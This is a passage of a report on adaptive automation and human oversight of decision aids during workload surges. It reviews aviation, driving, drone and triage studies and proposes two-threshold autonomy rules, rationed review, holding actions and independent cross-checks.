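Johnson (2025) calls a system adaptive if it changes the division of work automatically, and adaptable if people make the change. Rouse, who helped develop the idea in the 1970s, favoured letting the computer start some changes, because overloaded people have little attention left for managing an aid.

Two experiments that Inagaki summarises support Rouse. Harris and others found in 1994 that letting people control the switching might work less well when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. In a 1993 experiment, tired people were less likely to turn on automation even when they were supposed to use it. Inagaki doesn't report the size of these effects.

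Other experiments favour human choice. In one, people doing several flight-like tasks at once managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to automate a separate tracking task, keeping a cursor on a moving target. Another team found a slight disadvantage when the computer did the switching. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) found in *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* that people with seven hours of training performed better when they could switch the tracking task between manual and automatic than when they had only one or the other. This shows that switching helps trained people, but not that they switch better than a computer would.

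People were worst at switching autonomy levels themselves when workload changed abruptly and when they were tired, and a surge combines both conditions. Trained people may choose the level well when they can see the work coming but still need help in a sudden surge, such as after a bombing.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared the two arrangements with 24 US Army aviators. Each flew four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator, tracking a target, watching lights, answering radio calls and balancing fuel tanks. A model calculated workload from the tasks on the screen. When workload passed an upper limit, the system either automated a task itself or changed the colour of a switch to suggest that the pilot do so. When workload fell below a lower limit, the system either gave a task back or suggested that the pilot take one back.

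Pilots who made the switch themselves scored 0.84 out of 1 on questions about how well they understood the situation, compared with 0.64 when the system switched. Both groups of ratings for workload were almost the same, at 61 and 62 out of 100, so making the switch did not seem to add to the pilots' workload. But the higher score may partly reflect memory, because one question asked which tasks had recently been automatic, and people tend to remember switches they have pressed. On questions about the immediate state of the display, pilots who made the switch themselves scored lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.64.

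The suggestions may also explain why choosing took so little effort. The system had already picked the task and the moment, so the pilot only had to accept or ignore a suggestion shown by a coloured switch. Rouse's objection applies more strongly to an aid that needs instructions.

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) also tested suggestions, in a simulated fighter mission. Performance averaged 64% with no assistance, 81% with an autopilot that pilots could turn on, and 89% when an AI recommended taking over and the pilot could accept or refuse. The share of missed strikes fell from 33% to 12.5% and then 8%. However, pilots flew the three arrangements in that order twice, on an almost identical mission, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Unlike the autopilot, the AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, so the test doesn't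 isolate the effect of who initiates the switch.

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports an experiment in which seventeen students kept two reservoirs at safe levels while resetting gauges and responding to a coloured bar. Overall performance was best when the computer took over the gauges after performance fell on both the main task and a secondary one, and the student decided when to take them back. But the gain depended on heavy use of automation. A hospital that copied this arrangement might find the aid still acting alone long after a surge in workload had ended.

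### Confusion and rapid cycling

Every switch gives people a chance to misunderstand who is doing what. Montgomery found that mode errors, in which students responded to the gauges while the computer was handling them, were most common when the computer switched in both directions. In a second experiment, the share of such errors fell when the system signalled the student to make the change instead of just announcing it.

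Mode confusion can be fatal. According to Inagaki, the pilots of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer had a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots would have noticed the difference if they had read the displays carefully. A triage nurse could make a similar mistake by assuming that a patient was waiting for her approval when the aid had already placed him.

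Frequent switching could multiply these mistakes. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) explain how a system might start to cycle. High workload triggers automation, conditions improve within moments, and the system returns the task to the operator. Resuming it raises the operator's workload, which triggers automation again.

In a test of fixed cycles, six pilots tracked a target while managing fuel and watching instruments. Tracking alternated between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Pilots tracked most accurately with the 15-second cycle and significantly less accurately with the 60-second one. These results conflict with the conclusion in the paper's abstract, which Inagaki repeats, that very short cycles are disruptive.

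The short cycle seemed to take more effort, though with six pilots the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the first 15 seconds after pilots regained control, tracking was about equally good for all cycle lengths. Tracking was worse overall with longer cycles because errors built up later in the manual periods, perhaps as pilots tired. So the experiment is weak evidence against short cycles, at least for a simple task that people can resume almost at once.

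There was a hint that pilots managed fuel less well just after they took back a harder tracking task. Three of the five who completed a questionnaire said they could not immediately track at their best. A test that scored only the task being switched could miss a decline in the others.

### Handing back control in an emergency

Research on automated driving measures how long people need to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. People respond faster when danger is close, but not necessarily well. In *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers had either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. With five seconds, they decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

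People need time to regain full control after they take over from an automated system. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. They did better when the car handed back control at a regular time than when it did so because they had been looking away from the road and were therefore least ready to take over.

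A similar handover occurred in the braking experiment by Inagaki and colleagues, where the car left hard braking to drivers who had come to rely on its warnings. An AI that handles routine cases and refers difficult ones to a person also returns control at the worst time. GPT-5 refers more decisions to people when under pressure, which could have this effect during a surge in workload.

Switching control between a person and an aid can be worse than leaving either in charge throughout, as an invented example shows. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cases are easy and 50 are hard. A person errs in 2% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, while an aid errs in 1% and 30%. A person who has lost track of events and is suddenly given a hard case errs half the time.

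| Who decides | Errors in easy cases | Errors in hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person throughout | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| The aid throughout | 9.5 | 15 | 24.5 |
| The aid, then a well-prepared person for hard cases | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 |
| The aid, then an unprepared person for hard cases | 9.5 | 25 | 34.5 |

Dividing the work by ability does best if the person's error rate is 20%, because each side gets the cases it handles better. That rate assumes the person has been following events. If the handover raises it above 30%, the aid does better alone, and above 39%, switching does worse than both fixed arrangements.

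Giving work to a machine at peak workload doesn't carry this risk if the machine already has the data it needs, because it doesn't have to regain awareness of the situation. A system should therefore take over work quickly when workload rises and wait longer before handing it back.

### A rule with two thresholds

Consider a telephone triage service with 100 nurses, who normally approve every recommendation from an aid. In a surge, the aid may direct low-risk callers without approval, if tests have shown that it does so safely at that load. If *r* calls arrive per minute, each takes *v* minutes to check, and *n* nurses are on duty, the load is

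*r* × *v* / *n*

When 225 calls arrive every ten minutes and each check takes four minutes, the load is 90%. Delays rise steeply above that load, so it is a reasonable point to raise the aid's autonomy.

The rule should be based on the workload nurses would have if they checked every call, not on their current workload. If the aid takes 40% of calls, the nurses' workload falls from 90% to 54% of their time. A rule based on the lower figure might return the calls before the surge ends, which would push the workload back to 90%.

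Ordinary chance also makes the load vary. If calls arrive independently, a ten-minute count that averages 225 will typically be about 15 too high or too low, which moves the load by 6 points. A single threshold would turn some of this noise into switches, so the level for lowering autonomy should be well below the level for raising it. This gives a simple rule:

1. Raise the aid's autonomy when the load reaches 90%.
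2. Lower it when the load falls to 75%.
3. Stay in each state for at least 30 minutes.

Scallen and colleagues proposed a minimum time of this kind to prevent cycling. Its length should depend on how much each switch disrupts the nurses' work. If nurses need three minutes to readjust, with a 30-minute minimum they lose at most about a tenth of their time. The table compares the rule with a single threshold at 90%. "Raised" means the aid handles low-risk callers alone.

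| Minutes | Load | One threshold | Two thresholds and a minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | Normal | Normal |
| 10 | 85% | Normal | Normal |
| 20 | 92% | Raised | Raised |
| 30 | 88% | Normal | Raised |
| 40 | 93% | Raised | Raised |
| 50 | 86% | Normal | Raised |
| 60 | 91% | Raised | Raised |
| 70 | 78% | Normal | Raised |
| 80 | 72% | Normal | Normal |
| 90 | 74% | Normal | Normal |
| 100 | 93% | Raised | Normal |
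| 110 | 95% | Raised | Raised |

The single threshold causes seven switches, and the rule causes three. At minute 100, however, the rule keeps autonomy low for another ten minutes because the 30 minutes have not passed. The nurses can still keep up at 93%, but at 140% they would fall 400 minutes of work behind in those ten minutes, the equivalent of 100 calls. A declared disaster should therefore raise autonomy at once. This exception can't cause rapid cycling as long as autonomy then stays at the higher level for the full 30 minutes.

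Montgomery's second experiment offers some support for waiting before switching autonomy levels. Switching only if performance kept changing after crossing a threshold worked better than switching as soon as it crossed, and did so without heavy reliance on automation. Waiting also seemed to reduce mode errors, although performance on the secondary task fell slightly.

When the load falls, the system should warn the nurses, ask a supervisor to confirm the change, and send the nurses only new calls. It should repeat the request if the supervisor doesn't answer, since people may otherwise leave the aid in charge, as Montgomery's students did.

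Some actions should stay at the same level of autonomy whatever the workload. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for fleets of uncrewed boats that lets commanders lock critical actions to human approval before a mission. But its version of human approval also lets the boat act when a visible countdown expires, so a busy operator's silence would count as approval. The lock would need to require an explicit answer to ensure that a human makes the decision.

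The rule suits a large service better than a small one. At a desk with two nurses, the same 90% load means 4.5 patients every ten minutes, and chance alone typically moves that count by about two, which changes the load by 42 percentage points. No sensible gap between thresholds could accommodate that much random variation. A small department would do better to rely on a defined event, such as a call from the ambulance service about a bombing.

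### From tracking tasks to AI advice

An AI adviser can cycle between high and low autonomy for the same reasons as an autopilot, because any system that reduces the workload it measures can cause itself to switch back. Mode confusion should also carry over to AI advisers, but the time limits will not. Pilots can resume tracking a target within seconds because the screen shows everything they need, whereas someone who takes over from a coding agent may have to read an hour's work first. Triage falls somewhere in between, since a nurse can take the next caller without knowing about the last one.

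The finding that people switch automation well for themselves may be the least transferable to AI decision aids. In a tracking task, people can see their errors grow and turn on automation when they need it. Nurses or programmers who approve an AI's wrong answer usually see nothing go wrong at the time, so they may feel in control long after they have stopped checking. The simulator studies also used automation with simple, stable faults. Vogl and colleagues, for instance, fixed its performance at about 80% whatever the workload. An AI adviser may become less accurate during the same surge that overloads its users. A rule based only on the users' state would then give the AI more autonomy just as its errors increased.

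## Reorganising the work so that checking survives a surge

Raising or lowering an aid's autonomy leaves people with the same few minutes for checking, but an organisation can also change how it uses those minutes. It can make some decisions before the surge, reserve checks for the cases that matter most, slow the flow of work, redesign the display, or bring in more people and independent data.

### Deciding before the surge

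People can settle many questions before a surge by writing down what the aid may do, in which cases, within what limits and for how long. During the surge, the aid acts within those rules without asking for approval each time. A hospital might let its triage aid move adults up the queue but not children, cap the number of moves per hour because each one delays somebody else, and end the permission after twelve hours unless a senior doctor renews it.

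Some of the best evidence for deciding in advance comes from people working without AI. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6% of the key steps with a checklist and 23% when working from memory. However, the researchers had a suitable checklist for every simulated emergency, and a real emergency may not match any available checklist.

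A limit that suits normal conditions can be wrong in an emergency. An iced wing stalls (loses lift) at a lower angle to the air than a clean one, so a stall warning set for a clean wing may come too late. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a design that estimates the effect of ice from the way the aircraft is flying and tightens the limits to match. The designers decide beforehand how the limits should change with that estimate. But the estimate can be wrong, since in the paper's simulations long waves of sinking air slowed the aircraft in much the same way as ice did.

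Advance decisions also go out of date. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones following a prepared attack plan. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the participant had to remove it from the plan. Across all participants, the drones destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter session and seven in the busier one, though the busier session also had more cancellations. If cancellations went straight to the system that fires, nobody would have to remember to pass them on.

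### Spending the minutes where harm is greatest

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes to check 60 cases, and the aid errs in 5% of them. A missed error does 100 units of harm in each of ten serious cases and one unit in each of the other fifty. As in the earlier example of hurried checks, a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on each case catches a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/3) of the errors.

With no review, the expected harm is 5% of 1,050, or 52.5 units. Spending one minute on each case catches 28% of errors and leaves 37.6 units of expected harm. Spending six minutes on each serious case catches 86% of the errors in those cases and leaves 6.8 units. The unchecked minor cases add 2.5, for a total of 9.3.

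This plan lets through about 2.6 errors on average instead of 2.2, so a manager who counted errors without weighing them would think it worse. On these figures, the reviewer should spend nearly 14 minutes on every serious case before looking at any minor one.

The plan depends on knowing which cases are serious. The table shows what happens if some serious cases are labelled "minor" and minor cases are reviewed instead.

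| How the reviewer spends the hour | Serious cases mislabelled | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on every case | Makes no difference | 37.6 |
| Six minutes on each case labelled serious | 0 | 9.3 |
| Six minutes on each case labelled serious | 2 | 17.8 |
| Six minutes on each case labelled serious | 5 | 30.7 |
| Six minutes on each case labelled serious | 7 | 39.2 |

In the table, rationing beats the quick look even when six of the ten serious cases have the wrong label, but this assumes that mislabelling is unrelated to the aid's other errors. If the aid supplies the labels, one mistake can cause both. An aid that misses internal bleeding will recommend the wrong treatment and also label the patient low-risk. If every serious case that the aid gets wrong is also labelled "minor", the reviewer spends the hour confirming correct answers and the expected harm returns to about 52.5,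 even though the aid labels 95% of the serious cases correctly.

A separate sorting step protects against this. The reviewer could spend ten seconds on each case, ten minutes in total, looking for danger signs that don't depend on the aid, and then five minutes on each serious case. If the quick sort finds all ten serious cases, the expected harm is 11.9. Sorting adds less than three units of expected harm compared with perfect labels from the aid, and prevents about 40 if the labels fail in the way just described.

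MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, tested rationed review in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. An AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Scans with the highest score got two readings and the rest got one. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report in *The Lancet Digital Health* that this took 44% fewer readings than the usual method and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0. Gommers and colleagues (2026) followed the women until their next screening. In that time, 1.55 cancers per thousand women came to light with the AI and 1.76 without it, so the lighter review does not seem to have missed more.

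In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan, a safeguard missing from the example above. The AI's marks may also explain part of the gain. And screening clinics work at a steady pace, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists whose workload has just doubled.

### Holding actions and caps

A holding action limits the damage while a person checks. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment, a software company can delay a release, and a hospital can monitor a patient whose score is doubtful. If the aid was wrong, staff lift the hold, and the harm is mostly the delay.

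However, holds take up space. A department that holds 12 patients an hour for two hours each has 24 on monitors at any moment, and if the surge doubles the wait for a check, it needs 48 monitors. A hold also does more harm the longer it lasts, since a frozen payment may be somebody's wages.

People can waste the time they have by trying to get more. In the drone experiment, participants could ask for a later deadline on a target. One group had a display that predicted when several drones would need attention at once and recommended delays. That group asked for the most delays and had the lowest average score in the busier session, though with three people in each group, only its gap from the best group was statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues saw participants ask repeatedly until the last moment, when a refusal was likely, while other drones waited. The delays they got often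 caused trouble later in the schedule. A holding action is more useful if one press starts it without negotiation.

Capping the aid's output limits how much the operator has to check. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* tested three rates of replanning in a simulation where one operator supervised several vehicles. Rapid replanning could overload the operator and worsen the overall result. An aid that revises its advice every minute may therefore help less than one that revises it less often, even if each revision is a slight improvement.

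Research funders have begun to cap what people submit with AI's help. Since September 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit stops the extreme cases, but six applications from every researcher would still overwhelm reviewers.

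A cap on alarms brings back the problem of ranking cases by stakes, because an aid limited to ten alarms an hour has to select which ten to raise.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges gain time by halting all trading at once. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if a major share index falls 7% from its previous close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% (MarketBeat, 2020). The rules for these market-wide circuit breakers are also set in advance, so no official has to decide during a crash whether to halt trading.

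The first threshold, a 7% fall, stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Westlaw Journal's *Hindsight* (2020) describes small rebounds after the halts and lower prices by the close. The New York Stock Exchange, quoted by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, gave a more favourable account, in which the market stayed near the 7% mark for most of the remaining session on three of the four days and later fell almost twice as far on the other. Neither account shows whether the halts worked, because prices would still have fallen after a useful pause if the news justified lower prices.

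*Circuit breakers and market quality*, which the exchanges' trade association published, found that returns steadied, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased once the market reopened after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most. Both studies suggest on balance that the halts helped, but they rest on the same four halts.

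The main objection to halts is that people may rush to act before one begins. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* and report that market data support the model. In it, volatility rises steeply as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found instead that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020.

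The spacing of the thresholds probably matters. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Once the first halt ended, the market had to fall only two more percentage points before sellers would be locked in overnight. It hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities dropped the scheme. The first two American thresholds are six points apart.

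A software company could use a halt in the same way, by stopping all releases when faults pass a set level. Programmers who saw the halt coming might rush their changes through, and rushed changes are the ones that most need checking.

### Showing the situation or the answer

Changing the display can save time without changing anyone's authority. A status display describes the situation, while a command display recommends an action. The command display is attractive under a deadline because it saves the person a step, but the person might have noticed a mistake during that step.

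Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in a study of pilots flying through ice. Pilots can't see ice on the tail from the cockpit, yet 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots in a survey reported by Bragg and colleagues relied mainly on looking for it. The ice's location matters because the recovery from a tail stall is nearly the opposite of the recovery from a wing stall, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes things worse.

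Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The aids were right 70% of the time.

| Information from the aid | Approaches that ended in a stall |
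|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Right | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

These figures combine the two displays. By a rough calculation, an aid that was right 70% of the time would result in stalls in 39% of approaches, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate with no aid.

With either display, pilots given wrong information did worse than pilots with no aid. According to the abstract of the full paper, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, the loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in a 1990 experiment on identifying aircraft. Status information and recommendations helped about equally when they were right, but wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status information did.

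The two accounts of the icing experiment give different advice. The full paper recommends status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues allow that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. Their exception makes sense if the pilot would otherwise not act in time, but the aid still needs to be reliable because the pilot has no time to question the command.

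A display can also help users judge how far to trust the aid. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a continuously updated estimate of the icing aid's confidence. These pilots stalled less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and they more often reversed a response that wasn't working. The estimate helps only if it falls when the aid is wrong, which may not happen in an unfamiliar emergency.

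It is still unclear when to show the advice, and results from the alien puzzles suggest that the best time may depend on the user. But a designer could show the status at once and the recommendation a few seconds later, or on request.

### When nobody answers in time

Approval and veto differ most when people don't respond, but no experiment described here compares them directly. Olson and Sarter tested only approval, with thirty Boeing 757 pilots who each flew eight simulated descents. Each descent had a different conflict hidden either in an instruction from air traffic control or in how the automation carried it out. Pilots were worse at spotting the conflicts in how the automation carried out instructions, and worst when it did more than they expected. They may have checked that the aircraft would do what they had asked without checking what else it would do.

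*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) lists low trust in the automation among the factors that went with poor detection, alongside time pressure and high trust in air traffic control. Distrust did not protect pilots, who still have to know what to look for.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that most of them strongly preferred to approve the automation's actions, mainly because they wanted to stay in control. When workload was high, time was short or the task was less critical, they were more willing to let it act unless they objected. That is reasonable for minor tasks but riskier for important ones, because a busy pilot is the least likely to notice something worth vetoing. Of those surveyed, 78% said that automation had surprised them before.

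In the drone experiment, one of the three groups had a veto. The system armed and fired by itself unless the participant stopped it during a displayed countdown of up to 30 seconds. The other two groups fired by hand. In the busier session, the veto group had the highest average score, but its lead was significant only over the group with overload predictions.

Mitchell and colleagues also say in their summary that the veto group destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. However, they found in their analysis that the differences between groups could be due to chance, and people firing by hand made such mistakes too. Cummings and Mitchell also report signs of automation bias among people with the veto. The veto group answered side questions as slowly as the group with the least help, which suggests that keeping track of the automation took real effort even though it did the firing.

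A veto creates a further difficulty when the person must decide whether a problem is serious enough to justify stepping in. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, presented four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher with an imagined future in which aircraft chose their own routes and controllers dealt only with exceptions. In the scenario, one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its height just after it started climbing towards two crossing streams of traffic.

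The group first considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but that would overload the controllers. Controlling only the nearest ones might push aircraft together, and a warning would contain no useful information because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. One controller finally asked, "do we have to do anything?"

Dekker and Woods conclude that early intervention is hard to justify and late intervention leaves too little time. Their study was small and exploratory, and it used still pictures of a radar screen. But the group could not agree even without a strict time limit, so a countdown would hardly have helped. They recommend that the machine show when it is having increasing difficulty, instead of sounding an alarm once it can no longer handle the task.

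Even when a person knows exactly what to look for, a veto window has to cover the wait for their attention as well as the check itself. Otherwise the system is acting alone, however prominent the veto button is. If a check takes 20 seconds, a 30-second window is long enough for one proposal. If three arrive together, the person finishes the first check at 20 seconds and would finish the second at 40, after its window has closed, so two of the three actions go ahead unchecked. If the system needed approval before acting, those two proposals would have waited until the person could check them.

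Which is better depends on the harm from each kind of silence. Suppose that a share *e* of the aid's unchecked proposals is wrong, that a wrong action does harm *H*, and that delaying a right one does harm *D*. Silence should block the action when

*e* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *D*

If 5% of proposals are wrong, an action should require approval when a wrong proposal does more than 19 times the harm of a delay. Sending a patient home may well exceed that threshold, but ordering a routine blood test will not. The same triage aid could therefore need approval to send a patient home but be allowed to order the blood test unless someone vetoes it. A surge raises the harm of delay, because patients get worse while they wait, but it may also raise the error rate.

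If no one responds before the countdown ends, a third option is for the system to take a holding action, such as putting the patient on a monitor, and leave the main decision open.

### More people and separate checks

Extra reviewers help most when they arrive early. In the earlier queue, where 15 cases arrive per hour and each reviewer can check 12, one reviewer falls six cases behind in two hours. If a second reviewer joins then, the two clear the backlog in 40 minutes. If the second joins after eight hours, the backlog is 24 cases and takes two hours and 40 minutes to clear. A newcomer who doesn't know the aid may slow checking at first. If the first reviewer stops for half an hour to explain it, six more cases are added to the backlog. Hospitals that plan to borrow staff should therefore train them on a quiet day.

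A second reader of the same case adds less than it seems unless the two readers look at different evidence. On the curve used above, two people who each spend three minutes on a case catch 86% of errors, the same as one person spending six. Readers who rely on the same record can also be misled by the same mistakes in it, as at Minab. If one record reveals 60% of the aid's errors, giving the second reader an unrelated source that also reveals 60% could raise the most they can catch together to 84%.

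Second readers also need to work without seeing the first reader's decision, or they may simply agree with it. This takes longer because they have to start from the beginning. Reserving second readings for the riskiest scans, as MASAI did, is one way to limit the extra time.

Software can compare the aid's answer with separate data in every case, so that people examine only the mismatches. For a triage aid, it might compare the recommended level with readings from a wrist sensor that the aid doesn't use. Suppose an aid handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and the cross-check flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. People would then examine about 88 cases. At five minutes each, they would need a little over seven hours and would catch 32 of the 50 errors. If they spread the same time over all 1,000 cases, they would have 26 seconds for each and would catch about seven errors.

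Software can do part of this work. Anthropic, for example, automatically checks its coding agent's commands, although this check does not compare two independent records.

Cross-checks can fail in a surge for the same reason the aid does. If unusual patients or loose sensors made the cross-check wrongly flag 20% of the aid's right answers instead of 5%, staff would have 230 cases to examine, which would take 19 hours instead of seven. A hospital should therefore test the cross-check on simulated disasters as well as ordinary nights, and decide beforehand which flags staff will examine first if they can't examine them all.
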